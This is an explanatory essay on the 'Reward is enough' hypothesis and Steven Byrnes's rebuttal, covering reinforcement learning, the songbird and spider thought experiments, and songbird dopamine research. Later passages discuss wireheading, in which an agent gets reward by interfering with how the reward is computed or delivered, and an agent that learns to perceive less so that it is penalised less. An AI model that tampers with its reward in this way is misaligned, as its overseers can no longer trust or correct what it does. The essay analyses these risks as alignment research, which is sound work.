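# Steven Byrnes's "Reward Is Not Enough" and the paper it answers

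## What "Reward is enough" claims

*Reward is enough* proposes that a single aim, collecting as much reward as possible, could account for intelligence and the abilities that go with it. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at the AI laboratory DeepMind, published the paper online in May 2021. Within two months, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and studies the brain's algorithms, answered with *Reward Is Not Enough*, a post on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He objected that brains train different parts on different signals and that a safe AI would probably have to do so too.

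### Reinforcement learning

"Reward" is a technical term from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI concerned with learning by trial and error. An RL problem consists of an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each moment t, the agent receives an observation Oₜ and chooses an action Aₜ, and the environment responds with the next observation. Silver and colleagues write the agent as Aₜ = α(Hₜ), a function of its history Hₜ, which lists every observation and action so far. They write the environment as Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), a function of that history, the latest action and possibly some randomness ηₜ. Only the decision-maker counts as the agent, so a squirrel's paws and stomach are part of the environment of the squirrel's brain.

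Along with its observations, the agent receives a reward signal, a single number Rₜ that measures progress towards a goal at that instant. The reward function is the rule that computes this number. The agent has to learn by trying actions and seeing what follows, because it isn't given labelled examples of the right action. It tries to maximise cumulative reward, which may be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where a γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent can therefore do well to accept a loss now, such as a sacrificed piece in chess, for a larger gain later.

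Chess also shows why learning from reward is hard. The reward is set by the problem, not the player, and stays at zero until the game ends. Sutton explained the usual remedy in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). The player learns a policy, a sense of which move to make, and a value function, a running prediction of the final reward. The value function is the player's own intuitive sense of whether the game is going well, and it can be wrong. When that estimate jumps or drops in the middle of a game, the player can learn from the change long before checkmate.

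### The hypothesis

The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment, meaning that they help the agent collect as much reward as it can. Silver and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of giving each ability its own objective, such as labelling the objects in a photograph, parsing a sentence, or finding the equilibrium of a game. They think the single objective of maximising reward could produce all of these abilities, because an agent in a complicated world cannot collect much reward without them.

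Silver and colleagues claim that the abilities emerge without anyone rewarding them specifically. This is much stronger than the nearly trivial claim that a designer can in principle get any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, say with a reward for every correctly named object or every grammatical sentence.

"Reward is enough" first gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is satiation, the opposite of hunger. To keep hunger down, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the place, and bluff other squirrels about it so that they don't steal the nuts. Maximising this one reward therefore requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence. The second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which a person might measure by checking the kitchen now and then. The robot must recognise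 utensils through glare, clutter and caked-on food, follow conversation well enough to foresee a mess, and persuade small children to make less mess.

The pebble collector is the extreme case, since its reward, +1 for each round pebble, looks trivial. To maximise the count, an agent would have to recognise pebbles, carry and store them, find its way to beaches, and learn how waves and tides move stones. It would then go on to use vehicles, quarry stone, persuade people to help, develop new technology and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles.

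This is why Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters so little for intelligence. An agent needs its abilities because the world is complicated, and the world is just as complicated whether the agent is rewarded for pebbles, clean plates or a full stomach. A squirrel rewarded for survival time, avoiding pain or reproductive success instead of satiation would still have to see, climb and remember. They treat general intelligence the same way. Researchers sometimes define it by performance across a set of separate environments, but an animal lives one continuous life in which it forages, fights and flees, meets a new tree every day, and may get injured or have to survive a drought, so it already needs flexibility to pursue a single reward.

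"Reward is enough" also argues that its account explains abilities better than the piecemeal approach does. An animal tells crocodiles from logs because crocodiles eat animals, and the harm from a mistake depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming, whereas a program built for the same task does it because somebody set it. Abilities that develop in pursuit of one goal also don't have to be fitted together afterwards, which had been a long-standing difficulty in AI.

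The hypothesis may be true largely by definition. Silver and colleagues start from the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and Sutton told AIhub that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The premise that could be false is that maximising nearly any reward in an ordinary environment requires nearly every ability, and the squirrel example casts some doubt on it. A squirrel that could talk, bargain and farm would presumably eat better than one that could not, so hunger in a forest favours language as well as memory, yet squirrels do not talk. Silver and colleagues could reply that they define the agent as having limited capacity, so it maximises reward only within its limits. But then the abilities that appear depend substantially on the agent's make-up as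 well as on its environment and reward.

### The older reward hypothesis

Sutton has long held a similarly named view, the reward hypothesis, which says that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn readers not to confuse that claim, about whether rewards can express every goal, with their own, which is about the abilities that arise when an agent pursues any one of those goals.

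Either could be true without the other. *On Tasks and Rewards*, a set of slides from a 2022 course of Precup's, contains a counterexample to a strict form of the reward hypothesis, in which the reward may depend only on the agent's present situation and action. The counterexample is the instruction "Always go in the same direction". In a simplified version, an agent passes two junctions and can turn left or right at each, and the designer wants the same turn both times but doesn't care which. Left and right earn l₁ and r₁ at the first junction, and l₂ and r₂ at the second. For both acceptable routes to be best, l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂ must each equal the highest possible total, M. The two unwanted routes earn l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂, and together these also add up to 2M. Since neither can exceed M, each equals M, so the unwanted routes earn as much as the wanted ones. Counting the previous turn as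 part of the present situation would solve the problem. The counterexample doesn't affect the pebble argument, which needs only one goal that a reward can express.

### The conjecture, and AlphaZero

The first claim does not depend on how an agent gets good at collecting reward. Evolution might have shaped it, or a programmer might have written every rule by hand. Silver and colleagues' second claim, which they label a conjecture, is that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated general intelligence. If that is right, they write, it offers "a complete pathway" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with something like the breadth of human competence. They reason that no designer can foresee everything a long-lived agent will meet in a world like ours, so built-in behaviour will not be enough and the agent has to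 keep adapting. If it can always adjust its behaviour to improve its cumulative reward, it must eventually develop any ability that is repeatedly needed in its environment.

One can accept the hypothesis as a way of thinking about squirrels and still doubt the conjecture. When his AIhub interviewer pressed him about the paper's lack of any account of internal models, Sutton defended only the hypothesis: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." But the paper also has a section proposing that reward maximisation may answer the question of how to build the agent. Lecture slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, are more cautious, presenting the paper as a "thought experiment" and suggesting "Interaction + Goals are enough" as perhaps a better name.

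The main evidence for both claims is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Earlier research on Go had divided the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own formal objective, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero's only objective was to maximize a reward that was 0 until the final step, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. By playing against itself repeatedly, it learned a value function and a sense of which moves deserved attention, and it used both to guide a search through possible continuations. In Go, it discovered new opening sequences and surprising shapes, and it learned to balance territory and influence and to play safely when ahead. In chess, the same method produced different skills, such as keeping pieces mobile and protecting the king.

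AlphaZero relied heavily on its learned judgement. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it evaluated about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional chess program it defeated. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong, and calls it surprising that a single architecture could handle three such different games. Shogi, for example, has roughly 10⁷¹ possible positions, while chess has 10⁴⁷.

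This is good evidence for one step of the argument, because king safety appeared even though nobody rewarded it. It is much weaker evidence for the rest, as Silver and colleagues partly concede. They call Go a simple environment and describe all their examples, which include Atari games and a robot arm learning to grip, as far narrower than what animals face. A board game also provides things that the world does not: exact rules that the program can simulate, millions of practice games in which losing does no harm, and an opponent that is always about as strong as the program.

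AlphaZero is also barely relevant to the claim that the choice of reward matters little. It was rewarded for winning, which is what people want from a Go program, and every skill that emerged was a skill at Go. Testing the pebble argument properly would take a learner with an odd reward in an environment rich enough to require all the other abilities of intelligence. The McGill slides *Reward is Enough* describe most environments used in RL research as "definitely NOT rich enough".

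### Prediction, imitation and evolution

Silver and colleagues consider the obvious alternatives to reward as the single objective that explains all of intelligence. Learning to predict observations, or to find patterns in them, may give an agent an excellent grasp of its experience, but the agent still needs some basis for choosing actions, even if it knows exactly what will happen when it turns left or right. They similarly object that minimising surprise, which some theories take to be the brain's objective, may produce several abilities but cannot be directed at an arbitrary goal.

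Imitating human data does produce action, and Silver and colleagues allow that with enough data one might imagine every human ability emerging from it. But they object that a system that copies people may never do more than the people in its data already do, and that it cannot optimise for non-human goals in non-human surroundings. Any fixed data set has similar limits. A large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester, whereas an agent that acts can test its ideas, find gaps in its knowledge and correct them.

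Evolution is an awkward case because it did produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal among many, and mutation and crossover as one way to maximise it. They briefly distinguish evolution from the trial-and-error learning that turns a baby's brain into an adult's. An AI could have other goals and reach them by other methods.

These arguments hold against each alternative taken alone, but they do not show that an agent could do without prediction or imitation. Silver and colleagues do not claim that it could; they explicitly allow an agent to use additional signals from its experience to help it collect reward. Their case for reward is that something has to select actions, which is a more modest conclusion than the title suggests.

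### What the paper leaves out

The omissions are mostly deliberate. Silver and colleagues say they will not go into the nature of the agent, and they leave the question of how to maximise reward effectively to the rest of the field. They mention that an agent might adjust its policy directly or break the job into parts, such as learning a model of the world and planning with it, but they do not choose between these. A successful agent may depend on algorithms nobody has yet discovered.

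"Reward is enough" also gives no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs before it learns something. It says that the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into the learner, and that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. This matters more for the conjecture than for the hypothesis, because an ability that must appear eventually is of little use to an engineer if it takes too long to learn.

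"Reward Is Enough" does not discuss safety. The word occurs once, in a remark about AlphaZero's chess king. Silver and colleagues note that people can supply the reward, through ratings or spoken feedback, and that this helps with goals too fuzzy to write down, but they do not discuss what happens if the reward is wrong. Their example of a pebble collector that persuades people to help and founds a corporation illustrates intelligence, and they never ask whether anyone would want such an agent in the world. Their argument makes that question hard to avoid, because if almost any reward in a rich world leads to intelligence, a badly chosen one could produce an agent as capable as a good one would.

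## Byrnes's bird and spider examples, and what "enough" could mean

Silver and colleagues describe an agent with one reward signal and don't specify its inner workings. Byrnes starts from those workings, and two of his examples in *Reward Is Not Enough* describe a brain that would learn the wrong thing from a single signal applied everywhere.

### The songbird

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine being a deity who is designing a bird's brain. The brain has a fixed circuit that scores the bird's song, and the bird learns by RL, within its lifetime, which actions to take. The deity wants the bird to sing well, so the obvious rule is to give more reward for better singing. But the bird must also spend time on other activities, such as foraging. Under the obvious rule, a bad singer earns little reward for practising and has reason to stop, even though it needs practice most. Giving more reward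 for worse singing would keep it practising but would also train it to sing badly.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that song quality rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 30 days of practice and then stays there. A day of singing gives a reward equal to the song's quality, and a day of foraging gives 4. A short-sighted bird, which compares only today's rewards, always forages, so its singing never improves. If it practised every day instead, the reward for singing would match the reward for foraging on day 12, but by then the bird would have given up about 24 units of reward.

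Byrnes tries several repairs. In one, the deity rewards improvement instead of quality, but in the example quality improves by only a third of a point a day, far less than 4. Multiplying the reward for improvement by 15 would raise it to 5 a day, but a bird that learned three times as slowly would then get less than 2 and quit. Byrnes objects that a bird that is bad and improving slowly should keep practising, yet it would find practice unrewarding.

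The deity could instead attach reward to the idea "I want to be able to sing well", much as an adult human can want to get out of debt. Byrnes doubts that most birds can think anything so complicated. Even if they could, there would have to be a genetic mechanism for finding that idea in a brain that learned its ideas from experience, and for marking it as desirable. Another option is to rewrite the bird's memories after each session so that practice seems more rewarding in retrospect. Byrnes doubts that anyone could build such a mechanism without side effects. For example, the bird may need accurate memories of the same session to learn which notes went wrong. He also rejects giving up on RL for choosing actions, because he thinks RL is a very effective way to get around a complex, changing world.

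His solution is to use two reward signals. One area of the brain controls the muscles during the song, and it receives more reward the better the song sounds. Another area controls how the bird spends its time, and it receives more reward for practising the worse the song sounds. Byrnes adds that real songbirds evolved this same arrangement. In the numerical example, the second area might receive a reward of 10 minus the song's quality for each day of practice. The bird then practises until quality reaches 6, on day 18, when practice brings no more reward than foraging.

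If 6 isn't good enough, the deity can strengthen the signal. A reward of 40 minus four times quality would keep the bird practising up to 9. So the arrangement works only if somebody sets the strengths well. One commenter on *Reward Is Not Enough* worried that, although evolution can do this by trying millions of birds in a fairly stable environment, the designers of an AI that changes quickly may have no safe way to do it. Byrnes agreed that this was possible.

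### Could a far-sighted bird manage with one signal?

Another commenter, Mathieu Putz, who had read only the abstract of "Reward is enough", suggested that the second signal is an evolutionary shortcut that an AI might not need. He imagined an agent with a lot of time and computing capacity that tries singing and earns 1 unit of reward in the first minute and 2 in the second. Both rewards are small, so the agent may move on. With more experience of the world, it notices that trends like this often continue, so it has good reason to go back and find out whether singing could eventually earn a million units a minute.

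The invented numbers support him if the bird knows its own learning curve, with song quality still the only reward for singing. Over 100 days, practising earns about 150 during the 30 days of learning and 700 afterwards, or 850 in all, compared with 400 for foraging.

But practising is the better choice only if the bird is patient. If the rewards continue indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.95 a day, practising is worth about 100 and foraging 80. With a discount factor of 0.9, practising is worth about 29 and foraging 40, so even a bird that knew exactly how well it would eventually sing would do better to forage. A bird that doesn't know its learning curve also has to discover it. Putz's agent doubles its reward in a minute, which is easy to notice. A gain of a third of a point a day is much harder to detect in a song that varies from one attempt to the next, and the bird has only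 one short life to learn that slow progress can be worth waiting for.

Byrnes replied that he did not follow the bird example and asked what reward function Putz had in mind. He also pointed to his answer to a different commenter, who thought that reward could induce any incentives given enough time and energy. His example there was teaching an AGI not to kill all humans, which it cannot learn from experiencing the penalty because the penalty would come too late. A reward system that penalised the mere thought of a dangerous plan would have to understand the AGI's thoughts, and would practically be another AGI in need of its own reward. Marking the idea itself as bad would require finding it inside the AGI, which is the same difficulty as with the bird's wish to sing well. These problems are serious, but they don't rebut Putz on the bird, because its song produces a usable score every day.

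A single signal can control when a short-sighted bird practises and also teach it to sing better, if the signal depends on the bird's past attempts. Suppose each attempt at the song earns 10, plus the quality of that attempt, minus twice the bird's recent average. A typical attempt is as good as the average, so it earns 10 minus its quality, and the bird practises until it reaches a quality of 6, just as it did with two signals. An attempt one point better than usual earns one point more, so the bird also learns to sing better.

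In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues, including Silver and Singh, had a computer find rewards of this general kind. Their agent started each simulated lifetime knowing nothing and learned to maximise an inner reward within each short episode. An outer process adjusted the inner reward function over many lifetimes, so that agents trained on it would collect as much of the real task's reward as possible over a whole lifetime. The inner reward could depend on everything that had happened in that lifetime. In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moved between lifetimes. The learned inner rewards encouraged the agent to explore places it was unsure about, even though exploring might help only in later episodes.

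The general point was already familiar in RL. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) explains that a limited agent may behave better if its designer gives it a reward whose ideal behaviour differs from that of the original task. The bird example is therefore a good argument for rewarding the learner for something other than song quality, but a weaker argument for needing two signals. Two signals have an advantage if the bird can plan ahead. With the single history-dependent signal, a far-sighted bird could earn a reward of 10 a day forever by staying bad at singing. If separate areas receive separate signals, the area that allots time still has an incentive to keep the singing bad, but it can't do so unless it can interfere with the song.

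### Ned and the spider

In Byrnes's second example, the deity redesigns the human brain so that one learning rule can adjust all of it. When something really bad happens, the rule works backwards through what the brain has just been doing and edits the brain's connections to make it less likely to happen again in similar situations. The deity tests the design on a man called Ned. Ned is camping in the outback when something scuttling nearby wakes him. He looks and sees a huge spider charging at him.

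The rule makes camping in the outback less appealing to Ned, as the deity intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

The unwanted changes follow if Ned's brain relies on his own perception to tell that something bad has happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a spider approaches on one camping night in ten, that Ned opens his eyes with probability 0.9, and that he then recognises the spider with probability 0.9. If each sighting carries a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for a night's camping is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Halving his chance of recognising a spider would halve his total expected penalty, and so would camping half as often, so the rule doesn't favour the sensible change, which is to camp less.

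The argument fails if the penalty comes from the bite. Suppose a bite carries a penalty of 10, and Ned avoids it only if he sees the spider. The expected penalty is then 10 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.81), or 0.19. Halving his ability to recognise spiders raises it to about 0.6, so the same rule would now improve that ability.

Byrnes draws the relevant distinction in a follow-up post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. In textbook RL, reward depends only on the world, not on what the agent believes. In the brain, he thinks, reward mixes information from outside the learned model of the world with information from inside it. When a person considers eating a salty cracker, for example, a learned part of the brain predicts that the plan will bring salt, while the brainstem gets information about the body's need for salt directly from the body. An AI's designer may also have information from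 outside the agent's model. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers cases in which the designer who supplies the learning signal observes more than the agent does. A designer who could see into Ned's tent could penalise him for lying near a spider whether or not he noticed it, so Ned would gain nothing by keeping his eyes shut.

Still, an animal cannot rely on bites alone to learn to avoid spiders, because it learns nothing from a bite that kills it. Fear at the sight of a spider is useful because it comes before the harm. Any learner that needs early warning has to get some of its reward from its own perception, so it can reduce the penalty by perceiving less.

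Byrnes takes his remedy from *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay by Abram Demski, who also works on AI safety. Demski proposes that learning to act generally needs two levels, a protected one that learns to predict and another that uses those predictions to learn what to do. Under this plan, Ned's visual system would learn only to see accurately, and the penalty would change only his choices. Prediction is easier to train because events show directly which predictions were wrong, whereas an agent never finds out what its other options would have led to. Demski finds the division unsatisfying, partly because a mind with limited resources should concentrate on predicting what matters, which means letting practical aims influence the protected level.

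Putz also objected to the spider example. He argued that reward does give an agent an incentive to eventually learn to respond to threats by changing its behaviour and not its view of the world, and that it is unfair to compare an agent that has just started learning with a human whose brain was already set up by evolution. He added that if an algorithm cannot learn to change how it learns, the problem is the algorithm and not reward.

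Byrnes answered that he had deliberately chosen a case in which the agent's interpretation of the world affects its reward. That makes it a version of wireheading, which means getting reward by interfering with how it is computed or delivered. An agent cannot learn from reward that wireheading is bad, because wireheading by definition brings a lot of reward. Protection has to come from how the designer builds the agent, perhaps together with a suitable reward function. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that must infer its goal from rewards. The agent may conclude that what pleased its designers was the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that."

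Byrnes is right about wireheading that increases total reward, but not every misperception increases it. If Ned lost 10 units of reward for each fright and 100 for each bite, he would lose far more by not seeing spiders than by seeing them, so he would learn to keep looking, as Putz expected. Learned misperception remains a danger where the real harm is rare, delayed or fatal.

An agent that cannot learn that wireheading is bad may also never come to want it. Byrnes replied "unreliably, at least by default" when asked how his brain-like agents would avoid wireheading, and observed that some humans are hedonists and others aren't. He explains in the follow-up post that such an agent chooses plans by what it has learned to value, and that it learns mainly when reward differs from what it predicted. A child learns early that sweets are rewarding. When she later learns that certain signals in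 her brain accompany the same pleasure, she already expects that pleasure from sweets, so she won't necessarily start to desire the signals.

Putz later withdrew most of his comment. He said he had assumed a perfect reward signal, as if from an outside oracle, in examples whose point was that nobody has one. He thought they now agreed that a perfect reward may be enough in principle, but that real rewards will be imperfect and may not be enough, at least if there is only one. He was right to concede this about the spider, but he arguably gave up too much on the bird, because a patient agent's reason to practise depends on foresight and doesn't require an oracle.

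### Evolution or a single lifetime?

Byrnes is less confident about "Reward is enough" itself. He guesses that he disagrees with it, but says it left him "kinda confused". His main complaint is that Silver and colleagues do not clearly distinguish evolution from learning within a lifetime. He considers their claim trivial if reward means reproductive success and evolution does the maximising, since evolution did produce perception and language. But he considers it mostly false if they mean one reward signal training one brain during its life, because brains also rely on self-supervised learning (learning to predict their own upcoming inputs), extra reward signals and circuits fixed by the genes.

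Byrnes finds the same ambiguity in what "Reward Is Enough" says about AI. Reward might guide only an outer training process that searches for a good program, as evolution searched for good brains. Humans are proof that such a search can succeed. Or the program itself might learn from reward while it runs. Byrnes expects AGI to be more like the second case, but he thinks it would also need parts that reward does not train directly.

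The evolutionary version is less trivial than he suggests. Humans are proof that selection for reproductive success can produce intelligence, but not that selection for nearly any other goal in a rich world would do the same. Silver and colleagues make that broader claim when they argue that even a reward for collecting pebbles could lead to intelligence.

Silver and colleagues also take account of the distinction. They separate evolution from the learning that shapes an adult brain, and suggest that this learning maximises "an intrinsic reward signal" in the service of evolutionary fitness. A footnote adds that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal, as long as it serves that goal. For both points they cite *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, in which Singh, Lewis and colleagues ask which inner rewards would make an animal evolutionarily successful.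 Satinder Singh helped write both papers, so he was probably aware of the distinction.

The examples still blur the distinction. Silver and colleagues list both avoiding pain and reproductive success as rewards a squirrel might maximise. A squirrel can learn from pain, but its brain receives no count of its future descendants. They also discuss a newborn gazelle that must run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. They say that where the environment requires such innate knowledge, a reward-maximising agent will contain it, and that evolution supplies it in animals. So on their account, the reward an animal experiences does not have to train everything in its brain.

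This weakens the charge that their claim is false. Byrnes's counterexamples refute the idea that one signal trains every part of a brain, but Silver and colleagues never say that it does. They allow an agent to use "additional experiential signals", which leaves room for the self-supervised learning that Byrnes says is missing. Still, the stronger reading has some basis in their abstract, which contrasts reward with the view that each ability needs its own problem formulation, "based on other signals or objectives". A quick reader could take this to rule out other signals inside the agent.

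They could also appeal to their definition of an agent, which covers only the decision-maker. The brain circuits that compute reward could then be part of the environment, and it would not matter that reward does not train them. That defence would not work for Ned's visual recognition, because perception is one of the abilities they say reward can explain. The songbird poses a different problem. If its two areas are parts of one agent, that agent has two rewards. If they are two agents, each is part of the other's environment, and no single reward that the bird receives during its life explains its behaviour as a whole.

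Sutton resolved only part of this in an interview with AIhub, published in October 2021, four months after Byrnes's post. He said that reward is enough for the problem and not for the solution, and that it specifies the problem well enough "to drive the creation of the model". An agent may therefore contain a model of the world that it learned by prediction, provided that it needs the model to get reward. But when the interviewer doubted that simple rewards could account for human pursuits such as writing and dancing, Sutton gave AlphaZero and evolution as two examples of a simple goal leading to great complexity. He did not distinguish learning in one program from selection over generations, and he was speaking only for himself, not for the other three researchers.

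The McGill slides also support the reading on which reward defines the problem, since they describe a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could be a single "overarching problem formulation". They list evolution among the alternatives to reward, which suggests the lecturer had learning within a lifetime in mind. But the slides do not name the lecturer, so they are poor evidence of what Silver and colleagues meant.

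If reward only defines the problem, a bird with two reward signals is one possible solution to it, and so is a brain whose visual system learns from prediction alone. Byrnes foresaw this answer. He wrote that Silver and colleagues might call a system with many differently trained parts "just a more sophisticated RL algorithm". He did not object to that view, but said that neither the paper nor its title had given him that impression.

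## Does the brain learn from one reward signal or several?

Byrnes's objection depends on the biological claim that different parts of real brains learn from different signals. *Reward Is Not Enough* describes these signals by region. Early sensory areas learn purely by predicting their inputs. Some higher sensory areas receive a separate reward for finding and attending to important things, whether good or bad. The hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain, compute the main reward and do little or no learning. The amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotional reactions, and several related areas help compute the main reward and have their own training signals.

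Byrnes hedges most of this with "seem to". He also argues that we should expect it, because an animal would soon stop behaving usefully if the circuits that compute reward learned to maximise their own output. This explains why such a brain would work well, but it doesn't show that animals have one. Much of his evidence is in an earlier post, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, which he described as "me playing with ideas". In January 2023 he wrote in a note at the top that the post has "important errors".

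### What dopamine signals

The classic evidence comes from Wolfram Schultz's experiments on monkeys in the 1980s and 1990s. Neurons that release dopamine fired when a monkey got juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a flash of light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the flash instead. They went quiet if the juice didn't come.

This pattern matches a quantity from RL called the reward prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the current estimate of future reward, minus the previous estimate. Suppose the juice is worth 1. An unexpected flash raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so the error is +1. If the juice arrives on time, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if it doesn't, the error is −1.

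In the simplest version of the theory, dopamine neurons broadcast this one number widely. Byrnes instead proposed three kinds of dopamine signal, which he compared to ways of marking a test. The first is a general reward for doing well in life, like an overall grade. The second is a local reward for one circuit, like a grade for one page. The third is like a list of the correct answers. After a blow to the head, for instance, the brainstem can determine that the animal should have flinched a moment earlier.

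His general claim that dopamine neurons do not all behave alike is the best supported; some of them fire at unpleasant events, for example. His claims about particular regions are more speculative. He inferred the separate reward for attention from the wiring of the inferotemporal cortex, which recognises objects, and from reports that the area it connects to gets extra dopamine after bad events. He theorised that this cortex is rewarded for spotting a half-hidden lion, even though the lion is a danger to the animal.

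Byrnes had somewhat more evidence about the amygdala. An unusual group of dopamine neurons projects to almost exactly the areas where he expected learning from correct answers. But he had found no good evidence for or against each reaction having its own dopamine signal. His working assumption was that the hypothalamus and brainstem barely learn, while the rest of the brain, perhaps 96% of its volume in humans, starts out useless and learns everything from experience. He said he had not looked much into the evidence for this. A common theory is that early sensory areas learn by prediction. Byrnes made the stronger claim that reward plays no direct part in this learning, but *Big picture of phasic dopamine* leaves the subject aside.

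### The songbird's error signal

Byrnes's more definite example was the songbird, in which he claimed evolution had found exactly his two-signal solution. He cited a 2011 paper by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg.

Fee and Goldberg proposed a mechanism for how a bird learns its song. One area of the brain tracks the position in the song, and another generates variations in the sounds. Both send signals to Area X, the song region of the basal ganglia, structures that help animals learn actions. Area X learns which variations work at each moment and biases the song towards them, with dopamine as the likely error signal. In the passage Byrnes quotes, Fee and Goldberg explain why Area X needs so many neurons. They don't discuss there how a bird divides its time between singing and foraging, so the passage supports at most half of his solution.

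In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Goldberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons carry such an error signal. They studied adult zebra finches. Young males of this species memorise a tutor's song, usually their father's, and spend months learning to copy it. As Gadagkar explains in *Dopamine for performance evaluation*, a computer listened to each bird and distorted half the renditions of one syllable by playing a 50-millisecond snippet of another syllable over it. The researchers recorded the neurons that carry dopamine to Area X. These neurons fired less after a distorted syllable. After an undistorted one, they fired more at the moment when the distortion might have come.

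The second response suggests that the birds had come to expect spoiled syllables. If a clean syllable scores 1 and a spoiled one 0, spoiling half the renditions makes the expected score 0.5, so a clean one is 0.5 better than expected. Spoiling only 20% raises the expected score to 0.8, so a clean one is only 0.2 better. The researchers compared two syllables of the same song that the computer spoiled at different rates. The neurons responded more strongly to the clean version of the syllable spoiled more often, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect*.

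Later experiments showed that these signals can change the song. Two groups reported in 2018 that birds shifted a syllable towards a certain pitch if the dopamine inputs to Area X were stimulated whenever they sang it at that pitch, and away from it if the inputs were suppressed. Young birds made significantly worse copies of their tutor's song when these neurons were destroyed. But many parts of Fee and Goldberg's mechanism are still untested, including how Area X uses the error signal.

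### Does the signal go only to the song system?

In the 2016 experiment, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain region studied projected to the song system. These neurons signalled song errors, while most of the others did not. Byrnes took this finding from Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg's *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018), which adds behavioural evidence.

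Murdoch and colleagues played adult finches a short burst of noise, similar to a song syllable, whenever they sang a chosen syllable at a low pitch. All five birds raised the pitch to avoid the noise, by about 9 hertz a day on average. But when landing on one perch set off the same noise, birds came to prefer that perch. They spent 86% of their time there, and when the researchers moved the noise to the other perch, the birds moved too. Birds avoided a perch that triggered a flashing strobe light, but did not change their pitch to avoid the light.

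A single reward signal could explain the strobe result on its own. Murdoch and colleagues point out that animals find it hard to connect some actions with some consequences. Dogs, for example, struggle to learn to yawn for food. The noise result is harder to explain with a single signal, because the noise discouraged one behaviour and encouraged another. Birds preferred the noisy perch even while singing, so the effect of the noise did not simply reverse when a bird began to sing.

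Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, measured dopamine directly in two areas of adult finches' brains, Area X and a nearby area outside the song system. When they spoiled syllables as in the 2016 experiment, they found a clear error signal in all 19 hemispheres they recorded in Area X, but in only 2 of 9 in the other area. This is strong evidence for a signal about song quality that goes mainly to the part of the brain that learns the song.

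The separation is incomplete, though. The birds were also thirsty, and a light that signaled water raised dopamine in both areas, so Area X receives signals about ordinary rewards as well. When a male sang to a female, his dopamine responses to song errors and to water both shrank, and her calls during his song raised dopamine in Area X instead. One pathway can therefore carry signals about different rewards at different times, so a model with one fixed signal per area is incomplete.

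### Two studies of young birds

Adult finches already know their song, so these recordings didn't show whether dopamine works the same way while a bird is learning. Two studies published in *Nature* in March 2025 addressed this.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young male songbirds from day 61 after hatching to day 100. They measured dopamine in Area X with an optical fibre and used software to identify 25 syllables across the birds' songs. They scored each rendition of a syllable by how much closer it was to the bird's eventual adult version than the previous 11 renditions had been on average. Dopamine rose significantly after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Both responses came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began.

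They then tested whether dopamine predicts how the song will change. In each block of 150 renditions, they identified the direction of change in sound most closely associated with higher dopamine. Over the next 600 renditions, the song tended to move in that direction. As in the adult experiments, the signal depended on recent performance as well as the current attempt, so a poor singer could get a positive signal for a small improvement.

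Kasdin and colleagues judged quality against the song each bird ended up singing as an adult, so their main result doesn't by itself show what the bird was aiming for. If dopamine steers the song, the adult version will resemble whatever dopamine favoured. They partly address this with another analysis, in which renditions containing a newly acquired element of the tutor's syllable came with more dopamine than renditions without it. They also acknowledge that their data do not prove cause and effect, which would require switching dopamine on or off for particular syllables during development.

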